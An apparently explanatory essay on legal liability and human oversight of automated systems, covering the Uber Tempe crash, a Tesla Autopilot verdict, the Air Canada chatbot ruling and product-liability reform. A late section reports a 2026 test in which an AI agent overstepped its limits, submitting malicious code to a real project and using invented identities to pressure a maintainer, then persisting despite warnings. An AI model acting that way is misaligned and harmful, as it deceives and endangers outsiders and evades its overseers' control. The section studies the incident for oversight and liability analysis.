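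"Humans in the Loop" calls the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists engineers began making in the 1950s of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A lawmaker who reads such a list might expect a person working with an algorithm to combine its speed and consistency with human understanding of context and exceptions, and overlook problems that neither had alone. The person may get control back too late to use it, lose the skill the job requires, or fall into automation bias. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone is consistent with this.

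Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind for a human in the loop. A person may be there to correct mistakes, keep things going when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, or treat the people it affects with dignity. They may also be there to take responsibility, slow the process down, help people deal with the system, show that someone has done something about a problem, or keep a job that a machine might otherwise take.

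These roles need different people and different working conditions. If the hospital wants its duty doctor to catch wrong ranks, she needs time on the wards and the power to change the list. If it wants someone to talk to families, a good listener with a free afternoon would do better than a doctor with ten minutes. A rule that only says "a doctor must approve the list" provides a name for the form but supports neither role.

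Crootof and colleagues say they disagree with one another about leaving decisions to algorithms, and they don't argue for or against it. They advise regulating the person and the machine as one system, as regulators have done with some success for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They recommend paying attention to the design of the technology, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. They use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final version is better because it requires deployers to give overseers training, authority and support, but it doesn't specify how much time a doctor needs for 200 patients.

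The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated, which can give organisations a reason to add a person who does little more than click "approve". The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid the restrictions this way when an automated score nearly always decides the outcome.

### The operator as a crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

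Her idea is close to the scapegoating that Porter and colleagues warn about, but it adds that design can shift blame to an operator even if the company never planned it. The company only has to leave a person in a position where their mistake will be the last one before the harm and the easiest to understand.

The best-known recent example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking down.

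The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each time it started predicting her path from scratch. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. They had also programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. A few months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car.

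The investigators gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed were Uber's weak safety procedures, its poor supervision of its operators, where Herzberg crossed the road, and Arizona's lax oversight of automated vehicle tests.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, on undisclosed terms. In 2019 prosecutors said they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

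Vasquez does not fit Elish's description perfectly. She could have braked, and the investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, with little to keep her alert, and decades of research on automation had shown that people do this badly. Vasquez was prosecuted for her inattention, but nobody faced charges for the decisions that made it likely and allowed it to be fatal.

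The case also poses a problem for the tracing argument. Investigators could explain what the software did, almost to the tenth of a second, and trace it to choices that engineers and managers had made. If tracing settled who is responsible, those engineers and managers should have been held more responsible than the woman in the driver's seat.

Civil courts can divide responsibility more easily because they can assign each party a percentage. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found a driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash. The driver's Tesla was on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when it ran through a junction and hit a parked car. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about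 $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

### Liable without an explanation

Tesla made the system in that crash, but the hospital only uses one. A small Canadian case shows how a deployer can be liable even if nobody finds out why its system went wrong.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, stated on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told him.

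A tribunal in British Columbia ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. It rejected the airline's argument, which it described as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customers reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate and had not shown that it took any. It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

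Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal could decide the case without tracing how the chatbot produced its answer, because anyone could compare the answer with the airline's policy. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary. An airline would also be liable for a wrong answer from an employee, and no judge would ask for evidence of how the employee's brain produced it.

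Tschider (2024) explains in *Humans Outside the Loop* that, under American law, people injured by a product that uses AI may struggle to prove even a basic case because they cannot see how the product works. The company may also have limited its liability by contract. It can also argue that the user made a mistake, and in a minority of states an injured user who was even slightly at fault gets no compensation.

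Tschider argues that a company can use a human in the loop as a "liability shield" by telling customers or employees to supervise a system they cannot understand, then blaming them for failing to do so. She proposes a law that would shift liability to people outside the loop, such as those who choose the data, design the system and test it. An advantage is that these people could have made the system safer before anyone used it.

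The EU is changing its rules on defective products in a similar direction. A directive that covers products sold after 9 December 2026 treats software as a product, so a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective AI system even if it was not careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove the defect or its link to the harm, a court can presume that point, provided the person shows it is likely. Difficulty in tracing a system can therefore count against its manufacturer, even though under the tracing argument nobody is responsible for an untraceable system.

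### An agent with a general task

An AI agent creates a harder problem than a chatbot because a general instruction may lead it to do things nobody had in mind. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To measure the most they could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

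According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

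Nobody could match the invented identities to anything in the instruction. But AISI kept full transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, which is a much better record than the hospital has of its ranking. AISI could establish what the agent had done, but couldn't be certain why.

AISI attributes the incident to both the agent and the people who ran the test. The agent kept looking for a way to complete a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but it also overstepped in runs where the instructions were correct. AISI had not told it to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly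 enough" as models improved.

Anthropic's first response stressed AISI's choices. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the tests took place under "deliberately permissive conditions". In October, Anthropic was more critical of its own model, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and saying it had never seen a model manipulate real people in this way (Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). It still treated the faulty instructions as a mitigating factor, because they made success by permitted means very difficult or impossible, and said its usual safeguards would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

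Both organisations then replayed the worst run in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) stopped the run just before the model submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue. Even with 16 such edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When asked directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

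Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated, for reasons that did not support the claim. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found was for the maintainer being simulated. They suggest that this may be "motivated reasoning".

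Anthropic's replays gave slightly different results. When replayed from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. When replayed from the middle of the attack or later, it stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% with edits showing that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests a kind of "momentum" as the explanation. The two sets of results are compatible if a warning works before the agent has settled on a plan but does little afterwards. However, the teams edited different material at different points, so timing may not fully explain the difference.

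Asking an agent whether its plan is harmful is a poor substitute for being able to stop it. If a supervisor had asked Mythos 5, it might have answered correctly and still continued the attack. Newer Anthropic models began the attack in at most 13% of replays, but AISI warns that they also stated more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse in real use.

Anthropic and AISI could identify what people had done without settling why the model acted as it did. Someone at AISI had allowed internet access, someone had written faulty instructions, and Anthropic had trained a model that deceived strangers to finish a task. If the code had damaged the computers of the project's users, they could have cited all three actions, but it is much less clear how a court would have divided the liability.

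### Liability for what nobody foresaw

AISI says it did not anticipate the extent or severity of what the agent did. If Matthias is right about learning machines, it might seem unfair to hold an organisation liable in such a case.

The objection is about blame, but liability does not always require blame. In many countries, the owner of a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. The law puts the cost on the person who chose to keep the tiger because otherwise the injured person would bear it.

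Negligence does imply fault, so the objection is stronger here. But courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. AISI could not have predicted the invented identities, but it knew it was giving skilled hacking agents internet access without their usual filters, and an attack on an outsider is an obvious risk of doing that. In its defence, such access was common in these tests, and until then it had not been clear that models with safety training needed an explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone.

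What people can foresee also changes. Another laboratory that ran the same test in 2027 could hardly say that nobody had expected trouble, because AISI published what happened. Bot Mutiny reports that AISI has promised to run such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. Similarly, the hospital may be surprised the first time the system ranks a patient too low because nobody has ordered blood tests, but it should expect the problem by the fifth time. Under the EU's product directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

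In practice, liability without fault can also discourage people from using systems that help. Suppose again that nurses reach 88 of every 100 deteriorating patients in time without the ranking and 92 with it. If the hospital had to pay for every patient the ranking sent nurses to too late, but not for patients nurses misjudged without being careless, it would face eight claims with the system and none without it. The hospital would save money by switching the system off, but four more patients in every 100 would wait too long.

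That is a serious argument against singling out automated decisions for strict liability, but it doesn't justify leaving injured patients without compensation. New Zealand has a public scheme that compensates people injured by medical treatment without requiring proof of fault. A scheme that paid on the same terms whether a nurse or a system had set the order would give the hospital no financial reason to prefer the less accurate one. The family would still need another way to find out whether anyone had been careless.
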